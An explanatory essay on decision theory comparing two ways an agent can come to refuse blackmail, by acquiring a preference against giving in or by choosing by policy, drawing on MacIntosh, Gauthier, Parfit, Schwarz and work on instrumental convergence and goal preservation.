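# Refusing to be exploited: changed preferences or a changed way of choosing

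## The question and the notions it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm, government or machine, should choose given what it wants and believes. In many textbook decisions, the agent's surroundings don't respond to what it decides. For example, whether it rains doesn't depend on whether a walker takes an umbrella. But someone considering a threat will first think about how the victim is likely to respond, so an agent known for giving in attracts more threats than one known for refusing.

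An agent can come to refuse threats either by acquiring a new preference against giving in or by keeping its preferences and changing how it chooses. An onlooker sees the same refusal in both cases.

### The blackmail case

An example shows why refusing can be worthwhile. A threatener considers demanding something from a target and threatening harm if the target refuses. The numbers are invented and give the value of each result to each side.

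| What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target pays | −10 | +10 |
| Threat, the target refuses, and the threatener does the harm | −100 | −5 |

The threatener has bound itself beforehand to carry out the threat if the target refuses, even though it loses 5 by doing so, so the threat is not a bluff. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a case with the same feature, the Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She writes a computer program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees payment.

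Suppose the threat has arrived. The target can no longer get the 0 in the top row and will lose either 10 by paying or 100 by refusing, so paying is clearly better.

The threatener decides first, based on how it expects the target to respond. If it expects the target to pay, it expects to gain 10 by making a threat. If it expects the target to refuse, it expects to lose 5 by making one, so it does better to leave the target alone. It therefore threatens only the targets it expects to pay. A target that the threatener knows will pay ends up with −10, while one that it knows will refuse ends up with 0 because it is never threatened.

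Comparing −10 with −100 compares two acts open to a target already under threat, while comparing 0 with −10 compares two kinds of target. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), gave an example in which the two comparisons favour different choices. Two people share a desert island, and one of them, who has a bomb and always fulfils his threats, intends to enslave the other. The other turns himself into someone who ignores threats, reasonably expecting that this will keep him free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the man with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit thought it could be rational to become someone who ignores threats and still irrational to ignore this one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), holds the same view about blackmail. He argues that a person already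 facing blackmail cannot choose not to be facing it, and should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that refusing is right even after the blackmail letter has arrived.

That quarrel is over whether refusing is rational. It leaves open what has happened inside an agent that does refuse.

### Two ways of becoming a refuser

Schwarz illustrates both possibilities with a story about Donald, who has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy, who has found out. If Donald refuses to pay hush money and exposes her as a blackmailer, both of them suffer, and he suffers more than if he had paid. Stormy knows this and blackmails him. Donald could escape by following a different theory of choice, under which he should refuse. He could also develop such a strong sense of pride that he would rather see them both suffer than submit. Refusing would then be what he most wants to do, so he should refuse even under the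 ordinary theory of choice.

Pride can be added to the blackmail case as a dislike of giving in. Paying is worth −10 to the target and refusing is worth −100, so the target will prefer to refuse if this dislike lowers the value of paying by more than 90. If it lowers the value by 140, paying is worth −150, and the target refuses because −100 is better than −150. This target is a *refuser by preference*. A *refuser by method* still values the three results at 0, −10 and −100, but refuses because of how it chooses an act based on those values.

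Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe how an artificial general intelligence, a machine with reasoning ability as broad as a human's, could avoid exploitation by changing its preferences. It could make itself a poor target for blackmail by publicly giving itself a strong dislike of yielding. The change has to be public because a blackmailer who cannot detect it will not be deterred, and the same is true of a change in how the machine chooses.

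When an agent stops giving in to threats, has it changed what it wants or how it pursues what it wants? Answering this requires a fairly strict vocabulary, because in everyday speech "she doesn't want to pay" could describe either change.

### What an agent wants

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". For example, the target in the blackmail case prefers losing 10 to losing 100.

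A *terminal preference* is a preference for something for its own sake; philosophers also call it "intrinsic" or "basic". An *instrumental preference* is a preference for something only because it helps to bring about something else. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) gives the example of a man whose sister has pneumonia. He has a terminal preference for her to live and an instrumental preference for giving her penicillin. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, but he would still want her to live. So a change in what someone is trying to do is, by itself, poor evidence that their terminal preferences have changed.

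A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent what an agent prefers and how strongly. The target's utility function gives 0 to being left alone, −10 to paying and −100 to suffering the harm. Only the order of the numbers and the relative sizes of the gaps between them matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that one can multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant without changing the preferences they represent, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The target's −10 and the threatener's +10 are therefore on separate scales, and one side need not gain exactly what the other loses.

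Here, an outcome includes every fact about the situation that matters to the agent. For an agent without pride, losing 10 to a blackmailer and losing 10 through a hole in a pocket may be the same outcome. For a refuser by preference, they must be different outcomes with different utilities, because such an agent dislikes giving in, regardless of the money.

Decision theorists disagree about whether a utility function measures something real, such as strength of desire, or is just a convenient summary of preferences. Anyone who goes further and holds that choices settle everything about preferences will find it harder to say how two agents differ if they refuse exactly the same threats.

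### How an agent pursues what it wants

A *decision procedure* is the rule by which an agent gets from its utility function and beliefs to an act. The standard one is to maximise expected utility. Where an act could lead to outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

where u(x) is the utility of outcome x. The agent works this out for each act open to it and takes the act with the highest total.

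The threatener in the blackmail case can use the formula to decide whom to threaten. If it thinks a target will pay with probability 0.9, a threat has expected utility 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5. Leaving the target alone has expected utility 0, so it makes the threat. If it thinks the probability is only 0.2, a threat has expected utility 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2, so it doesn't. The two options have equal expected utility when the probability of payment is one third. A target can therefore deter the threatener by lowering its estimate below one third, without convincing it that refusal is certain.

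Decision procedures need not be sensible. Yudkowsky and Soares mention one that picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. An agent using it in the blackmail case would pay, since "pay" comes before "refuse", but would refuse if somebody renamed "refuse" to "decline". Its behaviour under threat would change even though its utility function, and so what it wants, stayed the same.

A *policy* is a plan that specifies what the agent does in every situation it might meet. "Pay shopkeepers the marked price, and refuse anyone who threatens me" is a small part of one. An agent that chooses act by act takes, at each moment, the act with the best expected consequences from then on, so it pays when threatened. An agent that chooses by policy finds the policy with the best results overall, including how others respond to it, and then does what that policy specifies. This is the usual way of being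 a refuser by method.

### Threats and exploitation

A *threat* is an announcement that one will do harm, at a loss to oneself, unless the other side meets a demand. The blackmailer's announcement qualifies because the blackmailer would lose 5 by carrying it out. Miller and colleagues show how hard it is to say exactly where blackmail begins with the example of a barista, who also withholds something until a demand is met, in this case a latte until the customer pays $3.95. The definition works for the blackmail case, though the boundary is in dispute.

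*Exploitation* is gaining at an agent's expense by using a predictable feature of how it chooses. A threatener exploits a target's known habit of paying. Exploitation can also occur without a threat. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a dealer ten cents for each swap to a preferred stamp, and will keep paying as the dealer offers the same three stamps in a cycle.

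### Three things that pass for a preference for refusing

An agent who truthfully says "I would rather refuse" could mean any of three things, and much of the confusion in the subject comes from failing to distinguish them.

An agent might have an *instrumental preference for refusing*. Suppose a shopkeeper faces a demand for 10 and expects that paying will bring twelve more like it, whereas one public refusal will cost 100 and end the demands. Paying would cost 130 in all, so the shopkeeper refuses. With these figures, refusing is worth it only if paying would bring more than nine further demands. On the day before retirement, with no further demands to fear, the same shopkeeper pays. Only the number of demands still to come has changed. Such an agent has not become a refuser in either of the senses above, because it keeps its old utility function and its old procedure and refuses only when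 its circumstances reward refusing.

Or the agent might have a *terminal preference for refusing that it acquired for instrumental reasons*. This is the hardest of the three to keep clear. In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (1992) mainly discusses a nuclear power that wants as little harm as possible to come to anyone. Its enemy will attack unless the nuclear power is truly ready to retaliate, so MacIntosh argues that it should come to prefer retaliating if attacked. A critic may reply that the new preference is only a tool for preventing an attack, so the state should drop it once an attack has come. MacIntosh answers that the critic confuses "instrumental reasons for a preference with instrumental preferences." On his view, whether a preference is terminal or instrumental depends on what the agent finds worth preferring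 in the thing itself, not on why the agent came to have the preference.

He also gives a more everyday example, of a teenager who wants acceptance and discovers that he will get it only if he stops caring about others' approval. If the change succeeds, he really doesn't care, although wanting approval led him to change. Similarly, the refuser by preference may have acquired its dislike of giving in so that others would leave it alone, but when a threat does arrive, it refuses because it now considers giving in the worse outcome.

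The remaining possibility is *a rule of refusing that is not a preference*. MacIntosh makes the same distinction when he suggests that certain moral principles are better read as ways of choosing given one's preferences than as further preferences. The rule may be fixed ("never pay a blackmailer"), or the agent may reach it afresh each time by asking which policy is best. Either way, the rule adds nothing to what the agent cares about. After suffering the harm, a refuser by method regards itself as 90 worse off than if it had paid, whereas a refuser by preference, with paying at −150, thinks it got the better outcome.

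### Where the difference shows

As long as threateners are well informed and choose their targets with care, nobody threatens either kind of refuser, so the two fare alike. Their outcomes can differ when a threatener sends the same demand to everyone, without considering who will pay. The refuser by preference still values paying at −150 and the harm at −100, so it takes the harm. A refuser by method that chooses by policy, and that knows how this threatener operates, sees that it would have received the demand whatever its policy was. Since refusing would not prevent any threats here, it pays and loses 10.

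MacIntosh saw this difficulty for his own proposal. A state that simply prefers to retaliate might learn after an attack that the enemy's decision had been locked in and that no readiness to retaliate could have prevented it. The state would still want to retaliate, though doing so would achieve nothing. He therefore proposes that the state prefer to retaliate only against attackers whom its readiness would have deterred. A target could build the same exception into its dislike of giving in, and would then give in to the indiscriminate threatener, just as the refuser by method does. But it has to think of the exception when it acquires the preference, because afterwards it will judge any amendment by its new utility function, in which giving in is already terrible.

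An adversary would also attack the two kinds of agent differently. Against an agent that chooses by policy, the obvious move is to persuade it that the threat was coming anyway, for instance by posing as the indiscriminate threatener. This would not work on an agent that simply dislikes giving in. That agent can be tricked in another way, depending on how it distinguishes giving in from ordinary trade. An adversary that can pass off a demand as a price, however high, may never trigger the dislike.

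## Acquiring a new preference against giving in

In the blackmail case, if the target's dislike of giving in has strength k, paying is worth −10 − k to it. A target that chooses act by act therefore refuses once k exceeds 90.

If a threatener demands D and threatens a harm of H, the target refuses only if k is greater than H − D. A dislike of 140 is more than enough for the blackmail case. But if a threatener could do harm worth 200 and demanded the same 10, the target would pay, because paying would be worth −150 and refusing −200. A target that wanted to refuse every possible threat would have to rank giving in below any harm at all, and would then accept ruin rather than give up something trivial.

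A weaker dislike of giving in still helps somewhat against a threatener that chooses how much to demand. A target without this dislike will pay anything less than 100 to avoid a harm of 100. If the strength of the dislike, k, is 60, the target will pay only amounts less than 40.

The target has to decide whether to acquire the dislike using the utility function it has now. Suppose threateners misread a refuser and threaten it anyway with probability q. By the target's current utility function, becoming a refuser is worth −100q and remaining a payer is worth −10, so the change is worthwhile if q is below one in ten. If changing also lowers utility by c, the condition is 100q + c < 10.

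### The deterrence dilemma

MacIntosh defends this kind of change using the nuclear power mentioned earlier, whose enemy will attack unless the state is truly ready to retaliate. Philosophers call this the *deterrence dilemma*. Because the state wants to minimise harm to everyone, it prefers peace to an unanswered attack, and an unanswered attack to one followed by retaliation. In a later manuscript, *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh adds that the enemy can see the state's true character, so the state cannot bluff. The two will also deal with each other only once, so retaliating would not deter future attacks.

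Here the agent that needs the new preference is making a threat, whereas in the blackmail case it is the target of one. Both agents face the same problem, in that being ready to do something harmful to themselves would keep the adversary away, but if the adversary comes anyway, doing it only harms them.

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out. Mark Vorobej reasoned that because retaliating would be irrational, a rational agent cannot intend it. On his view, a rational state that hates harm cannot prevent harm by threatening to retaliate. MacIntosh wanted to show that such a state could deter an attack without ever having to do what it considers worse.

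### MacIntosh's argument

He starts from the standard principle that a rational choice maximises expected utility according to the preferences the agent has when it chooses. This is usually a reason for an agent to keep its preferences, since it is more likely to bring about what it wants if it goes on wanting it. But when others can see what an agent wants and respond to it, the agent may get more of what it now wants by coming to want something else. The nuclear power can expect less harm if it comes to prefer retaliating over leaving an attack unanswered. Acquiring that preference therefore maximises expected utility by its present preferences, so the state should acquire it. If the enemy attacks anyway, the same principle applied to the new preferences implies that the state should retaliate.

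Neither the state nor the blackmail target ever acts against the preferences it has at the time. The target acquires its dislike of giving in because 0 is better than −10, and it later refuses because −100 is better than −150.

In MacIntosh's illustrative figures, retaliating would certainly cause 50 harms, so refraining saves 50. Preferring to retaliate has a 0.99 chance of saving 100 harms and a 0.01 chance of ending in 100, which gives it an expected value of about 98. This is more than 50, so the state should acquire the preference. He compares the two directly because the state cannot have both, since it will not refrain if it really has the preference. The comparison applies before an attack. Afterwards there is nothing left to deter, and refraining is better by 50 according to the old preferences. The argument therefore works only if the state is right to stop judging by those preferences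 once it has replaced them.

MacIntosh's case for the state changing its preferences, and not merely adopting a rule of retaliating, relies on a further premise: an agent that follows a rule against its own preferences chooses irrationally when the time comes. In a later manuscript, he raises this against Gauthier as the *reversion problem*. Suppose a target keeps its old utilities of −10 and −100 and adopts a rule of refusing. Once a threatener has decided whether to threaten it, the rule can have no further effect on the threatener. The same utilities that favoured adopting the rule now favour dropping it and paying. A threatener that foresees this will not be deterred. A target whose utilities have changed has no such reason to give in. Those who think a rational agent can choose by policy reject MacIntosh's premise, and the choice between changing preferences and adopting a rule depends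 largely on whether they are right.

### Wanting something because it is useful to want it

Standard decision theory takes an agent's ends as given and assesses only its choice of means. The philosopher Schmidtz (2008) looks beyond this model to explain how people could also adopt ends rationally. MacIntosh stays within the model and still allows an agent to adopt ends rationally, because his agent judges a new end by how well having it would serve the old ones.

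Philosophers have generally recognised three grounds for preferring something: it is objectively good, it has a feature the agent already likes for its own sake, or it would help bring about something the agent already wants. MacIntosh adds a fourth, that *preferring it* would help bring about something the agent already wants. The blackmail target learns that hating to pay would be useful, but nothing new about paying itself, which still costs 10. Like the teenager's indifference to approval, the resulting preference is terminal even though the target acquired it for its usefulness. MacIntosh's agent changes what it wants in order to get what it wanted before, whereas the Stoics advised people to stop wanting what they cannot have.

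Gregory Kavka, a philosopher who had written on deterrence and who refereed MacIntosh's paper, doubted that preferences could be justified this way. If the only reason for each preference is that having it serves an earlier one, it is hard to see why satisfying any of them should matter. MacIntosh replies that having a terminal preference for something is the same as its mattering to you. In his view, the preferences people are born with need no justification, and reasons become relevant only when someone is considering a change.

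A harder objection compares preferences with beliefs. It would be irrational to believe something only because you were paid to, so perhaps it is also irrational to acquire a preference for the benefits of having it. MacIntosh answers that beliefs are judged by evidence, and that preferences have no equivalent standard unless some things are objectively preferable. If some things are, a preference for retaliating looks like a deliberate misreading of the facts. He replies that the facts might include both an obligation to have the preference and an obligation not to retaliate. The dilemma would then return, and the state should act on whichever obligation was stronger.

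This second reply seems weaker. A believer in objective value could say that the state ought to give itself the preference even though the preference would be mistaken, much as a patient might do well to take a pill that causes a comforting false belief. Parfit judged the demand for a coconut similarly, approving of the change but not of the act it led to.

### After deterrence has failed

In the blackmail case, the agent will not drop its new preference once deterrence has failed, although the earlier critic wanted it to. A target with a dislike of 140 for giving in could consider removing the dislike and then paying. By its old utility function, this would be 90 better than refusing. By its current one, the plan is worth −150 because it ends in giving in, while refusing is worth −100, so the target keeps the dislike and refuses. MacIntosh adds that such an agent has no reason to regret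 having changed, because it judges the change by its new values.

A critic may object that this makes the agent a slave to a preference that has outlived its use, and that the agent might as well have handed the decision to a machine. MacIntosh replies that the agent acts willingly throughout, because it wanted the new preference when it acquired it and wants to retaliate when it does so. He also denies that the new preference is alien to the agent and in conflict with its other preferences, since the agent has changed its whole ranking and its "real" preferences are the ones it has now.

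That answers the critic only if the ranking has really changed. Someone may instead feel a surge of pride and still think that, all things considered, paying would be better. If they refuse in that state, the complaint about slavery looks fair.

### Kavka's charge of self-corruption

Kavka distinguished several ways a rational agent might turn itself into one that retaliates, and he regarded all of them as corruption. They are easiest to tell apart using the numbers from the blackmail case.

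- The target still values paying at −10 and the harm at −100, but gives itself a tendency to refuse anyway.
- The target acquires a dislike of 60 and a tendency to act on it. Paying is now worth −70, which is still better than −100, yet it refuses.
- The target acquires a dislike of 140, or comes to believe something that makes refusing look better, and refuses because refusing now comes out ahead.

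MacIntosh agrees that an agent corrupts itself if it acts against the balance of its preferences or changes its beliefs for convenience. By that standard, a refuser by method, which keeps the values −10 and −100 and still refuses, also looks corrupt. He defends only the agent that changes its preferences thoroughly and keeps its beliefs honest. He argues that to call this agent irrational, Kavka needs a standard that the agent fails to meet, and that the only one available is the agent's old preferences, which made it right to change.

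Still, the old preferences can favour the change but count against the act it leads to. Someone who shares the state's original horror of harm can consistently say that becoming ready to retaliate was a good bet, that the bet failed, and that retaliating now makes things worse. MacIntosh's reply shows that retaliating is not irrational given the state's new preferences, but it does not show that the old preferences are irrelevant to the act.

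Kavka accepted that it could be rational to arrange for retaliation, for instance by handing the decision to a machine, to someone who wanted to retaliate, or to a modified version of oneself. But he denied that an agent could come to want retaliation just by reasoning about its advantages.

He was also concerned with morality. A good person might want to minimize harm and also want never to become less averse to causing it. MacIntosh points out that these wishes conflict in the deterrence dilemma, so the person has to rank them. Someone who cares most about preserving their character does not face the dilemma, because for them the change would not be worth making. The same holds on a smaller scale in the blackmail case. If the target would count losing its easy-going nature as a loss of 15, it does better to stay as it is and lose 10.

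### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's *toxin puzzle*, published in 1983, tests whether anyone can acquire an attitude because having it would bring a reward. Someone offers you a million dollars if tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you sick for a while. You get the money for the intention, whether or not you then drink. Once the money is settled, you will have no reason to drink. You know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

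MacIntosh's solution is to come to prefer drinking the toxin. You then intend to drink, collect the million, and drink the next day because you want to. The nausea will be unpleasant whatever you decide to want, but MacIntosh distinguishes finding something unpleasant from preferring to avoid it. A martyr may think it nobler to save others by suffering than by an easier method, and so prefer the suffering without finding it pleasant.

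Even so, seeing that a preference would be useful seems to produce only a wish to have it. Someone convinced that they would be happier if they liked opera doesn't immediately start liking it. MacIntosh holds that in an ideally rational agent the preference would change directly, just as a belief changes when the evidence does. He doesn't think it matters that one preference is tied to many others, since a person who learns that it is raining revises a whole set of beliefs about umbrellas and wet streets without special effort. But the comparison with belief assumes what the critic doubts, because evidence for a belief bears on whether it is true, while the million dollars has no bearing on what drinking the toxin is like.

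According to MacIntosh, agents that cannot change their preferences directly can use slower means, such as conditioning themselves with rewards. The cost of doing so is c in the condition 100q + c < 10. Slow conditioning may be good enough for a target that expects threats over many years, but it will not win the million dollars, because that offer expires tonight. MacIntosh accepts that some people may be unable to change at all. They fall short of ideal rationality but have an excuse, and they shouldn't sign a contract for a house that depends on money they cannot get.

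### Changing as little as possible

An agent's old preferences normally serve it well, so MacIntosh advises it to alter them only where the situation requires, a principle he calls "minimum mutilation". Someone facing the toxin puzzle should keep avoiding nausea except where intending to bring it on was the condition for a million dollars. A critic may object that it makes no sense to like one bout of nausea and hate others just like it. MacIntosh replies that the preference is for a package that includes the earlier intention and the reward. The person treats like cases alike, and would drink again if someone repeated the offer.

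The blackmail target should correspondingly come to dislike paying threateners whom its readiness to refuse would have deterred. This dislike should not extend to spending money or giving in to people generally, or to paying an indiscriminate threatener, who would make the threat even if the target were ready to refuse.

Being threatened does not by itself prove that the exemption applies. MacIntosh notes that deterrence only lowers the chance of an attack, so an enemy may attack even though the state's readiness made an attack less likely. The target must therefore estimate the probability p that this threatener was open to deterrence. If the target's dislike of giving in, set at 140, applies only to such threateners, paying has an expected utility of −10 − 140p. The target refuses if this is below −100, that is, if p is above about 0.64.

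So a threatener can get its money by persuading the target that there is a better than 36 per cent chance that the threat was coming anyway. The exemption leaves the refuser by preference open to the same trick as an agent that chooses by policy. A stronger dislike gives some protection, since at 900 the target pays only if it thinks p is below one in ten. But it also makes the target refuse more of the threateners that could not have been deterred, losing 90 each time. The exemption also makes the two kinds of refuser more alike, because the preference now depends on how the other side would have responded, which a policy chooser takes into account.

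### Giving an agent pride from the start

Schwarz considers the problem as someone designing an agent. He keeps *causal decision theory*, the standard theory on which an agent judges each act by what it would bring about, and changes the agent's utility function. He observes that agents that follow Yudkowsky and Soares's rival theory rarely face blackmail, but that vengeful causal decision theorists rarely face it either. If he wanted to build an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a causal decision theorist that cares what happens to others.

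His other example is a prisoner whose clone is in the next cell. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison, and if both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten. A prisoner who cares only about her own sentence does better to confess whatever the clone does. If she cares about both sentences equally, silence is better when the clone is silent, because the total is two years rather than ten, and no worse when the clone confesses, because the total is ten either way.

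But concern for others would not protect the blackmail target. Suppose the two payoff scales are comparable and the target gives the threatener's payoff the same weight as its own. Paying is then worth −10 + 10 = 0 and refusing is worth −100 − 5 = −105, so the target pays even more readily. It needs the vengeful streak instead. Suppose it loses v for every unit the threatener gains, and gains v for every unit the threatener loses. Paying is then worth −10 − 10v and refusing is worth −100 + 5v, so it refuses once v exceeds 6. But such a target would give up 6 units to make the other party lose 1 even if nobody had threatened it. To prevent this, a designer would have to restrict the spite to threateners or use pride, which applies only to the act of giving in.

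Building the agent this way avoids some problems with MacIntosh's proposal. The agent never had other preferences, so it has not corrupted itself and doesn't need to be able to change its preferences at will. But Schwarz concedes that his agent would still miss out in *Newcomb's Problem*, where a demon puts a million dollars in a box only for people she predicts will leave another thousand behind. He doesn't think this matters much, since such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours.

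A reader replied on Schwarz's blog in 2022 that putting the fix into the utility function abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. The reader argued that we could then no longer judge decision theories by giving them the same goals and seeing which scores higher. Schwarz answered that somebody still has to decide what counts as success, and that by his own standard the rival theory fails. The reader's worry is easier to answer in the blackmail case, because a designer can still score every agent by the original numbers, 0, −10 and −100, whatever the agent cares about. A proud agent gets 0 if nobody threatens it and −100 if it suffers the harm, even though it prefers the harm to paying. But the designer has to accept an agent whose preferences differ from the scoring.

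### Whether abandoning a goal is irrational

Many writers on artificial intelligence expect a rational agent to guard its utility function. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual argument: if an agent aims to maximise a utility function and is intelligent enough to foresee that an act would change that function, it will never choose the act, because afterwards it would no longer maximise the original function. The blackmail case is an exception. The argument assumes that an agent does worse by its old function once it stops pursuing it, but a target that acquires a dislike of giving in does better by its old function, getting 0 instead of −10.

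Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, give a different objection to the usual argument. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different ultimate goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, supposedly including the preservation of their goals. Southan and colleagues distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing ends for good reasons. The usual argument concerns only means-rationality. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

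A man wants to run a marathon in the spring but gives up the ambition tonight. When he doesn't run in the spring, he isn't neglecting the means to any of his ends, because he no longer wants to run. A common reading of instrumental rationality supports this argument. On this reading, the rule forbids having an end and believing that some means is necessary to it while not intending the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* notes that one can comply by intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief. It also reports the objection that giving up the belief seems less rational than the other two.

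An obvious reply is that when the man decides tonight, he gives up something necessary to an end he still has. He wants to run the marathon and can see that he won't unless he goes on wanting to. A defender of the timing argument can answer that not running will be a failure only if he still has the goal in the spring. But the reply succeeds for an agent with a utility function over outcomes, because such an agent ranks futures by its present utilities, and a future in which it doesn't run ranks lower whatever it will want by then.

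Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives some support to the usual view. Using decision theory, he finds that even if one picks an agent's terminal desires at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that preserve them. But a bias is weaker than a requirement, and results about randomly chosen desires may be of little use in predicting what a particular agent will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a related argument on similar grounds, since knowing what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values is little help in predicting how that agent will behave.

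The timing argument doesn't fully support MacIntosh's proposal. If it shows only that abandoning a preference is never irrational, the blackmail target may acquire a dislike of giving in but has no particular reason to. The dislike would also be a weaker deterrent, because the target could drop it after a threat and pay without being irrational, and a threatener might reasonably gamble on that. The dislike deters only if the target still judges by it when offered a chance to drop it.

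## Keeping the preferences and changing the method

An agent that changes how it chooses in order to avoid exploitation keeps its original utilities, so anyone who thinks it rational has to explain how it can have good reason to accept −100 when it could have −10.

### Gauthier on intentions and acts

According to the theory Gauthier published in 1984, as MacIntosh sets it out, it is rational to form an intention if forming it maximises expected utility. It is rational to do something if it was rational to intend it, even if the act itself doesn't maximise expected utility.

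A threatener that can read the target's intentions fairly well will probably leave alone a target that intends to refuse, so the intention is worth forming. If the threatener makes its threat anyway, refusing will leave the target 90 worse off than paying would. Refusing is still rational on the 1984 theory, because the target was right to form the intention. Under that theory, the target may pay only if it discovers that this threatener was never open to influence.

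Parfit reports that the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote about nuclear deterrence in *Devil's Bargains* (1984), thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. But Parfit points out that the policy can succeed without the acts, because the intention deters the enemy and any retaliation is an unwelcome side effect of having that intention.

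Gauthier later changed his mind about deterrence. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he built a narrower theory around a story about two farmers, adapted from David Hume. Their crops ripen a week apart, and each would do better if they brought in both harvests together. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him. Both harvest alone and do worse than if they had worked together.

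The first farmer could get help by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he will return it. But Gauthier argues that he can't be sincere if he knows he will have sufficient reason to break his word when the time comes, and a farmer who always judges an act by its consequences does know this. Gauthier therefore judges a way of deliberating by all the effects of using it, including the acts it makes possible as well as those it selects. A farmer whose way of deliberating leads him to keep his word can give sincere assurances and get help with his harvest. By this standard, his way of deliberating is rational, and so is returning the help, although by then doing so only burdens him.

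Gauthier holds that an agent should keep an assurance if, when the time comes, he expects to be better off keeping it than if he had never given one, and may break it otherwise. Someone who rashly promises to meet a friend, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may break the promise. But a buyer who offers $100 for something worth that much to him should pay the $100, even if the owner would have taken $50. Sellers would not deal with a buyer who withheld payment whenever he decided he had offered too much.

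Carrying out a failed threat cannot pass this test. As MacIntosh explains, a state that retaliates ends up worse off than if it had never formed the intention, so under the 1994 theory it should not retaliate and cannot rationally intend to. Some promises fail for the same reason. Suppose another person will make it 80 per cent likely that he cooperates first if you guarantee that you will cooperate second. You might then have to cooperate with someone who has already failed to do so, so the theory rules out the guarantee, however large its expected benefit.

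A resolve to refuse blackmail fails too. If a threat comes anyway, the target loses 100 by refusing, whereas without the resolve it would have paid and lost 10. So Gauthier's 1984 theory supports refusing blackmail, but his 1994 theory does not.

MacIntosh thinks the later theory gives up too much, since it protects the agent from an unlikely disaster by leaving it open to a near-certain one. He also finds a contradiction in it. The nuclear power could arrange for someone to brainwash it into wanting to retaliate. The theory requires this arrangement because it would improve the power's prospects, but the arrangement would produce an intention that the theory forbids.

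### Choosing against one's present preferences

MacIntosh's objection to acting on a rule against one's own preferences applies to both versions. If a target cares only about the three outcomes and must choose between −10 and −100, none of its preferences favours refusing. Its refusal can at most express an intention that its preferences once favoured. The reversion problem also arises because the target has no preference that favours refusing.

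Gauthier answered the charge of reversion in correspondence with MacIntosh. He suggested that an agent whose commitments lapse as soon as they have served their purpose does not have the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others will know that its commitments are empty. MacIntosh agrees, but he doubts that any way of deliberating can last while the aims behind it stay the same.

If the agent responds to the threat by asking which intention would serve it best from now on, it will revert and pay. It can hold firm if it instead asks which way of deliberating serves it best over all the situations in which others might read it, because the threat doesn't change the answer to that question. MacIntosh's objection assumes that a rational agent must ask about its prospects from the present moment on, and Gauthier denies this.

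A critic might still say that being the kind of agent that refuses is merely useful, as holding a false belief can be. Gauthier rejects the comparison because beliefs have to meet a standard, truth, that doesn't depend on how people form them, and he sees no equivalent standard for single acts. On his account, an act is rational if rational deliberation supports it, and deliberation is rational if using it serves the agent's aim. So there is no fact, independent of such deliberation, that refusing is a mistake.

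Parfit replies with a case he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that drives him temporarily mad, and the robber, who sees him take it and knows its effects, realises that threats are now useless. While mad, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Madness benefits him, although burning the manuscripts does no good. If an act is rational whenever it comes from an advantageous disposition, then burning the manuscripts is rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

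He also asks over what period a disposition has to be worth having. In another version of his island example, the islander's disposition to ignore threats once saved his life. Now the other man threatens to blow them both up unless the islander gives him a coconut, and a rescue party has just landed. If the test is whether acquiring the disposition made the islander's life better on the whole, he should refuse and die. Gauthier could instead count only dispositions worth having at the moment of action, which would let the islander hand over the coconut. But being trustworthy is often an advantage only while people are making an agreement, not when they have to keep it, so this change would also excuse the farmer from returning his neighbour's help.

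Later theories of policy choice avoid the problem in the manuscripts case, though not the one in the coconut case. They count in an act's favor only what depends on choosing it. The robber would have left whether or not the man burned anything, so the robber's leaving doesn't count in favor of the burning.

### What a causal decision theorist holds fixed

A causal decision theorist compares acts by imagining each in turn. Everything the act would cause changes along with it, and everything else stays as it is. In symbols, the value of an act *a*, for an agent that has observed *x*, is

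EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*), *x*) · u(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. The expression do(*a*) marks an intervention, which means that the act changes and only its effects change with it.

In the blackmail case, *x* is the arrival of the threat. The target cannot change the fact that the threat has arrived, so both calculations include it, and the target pays.

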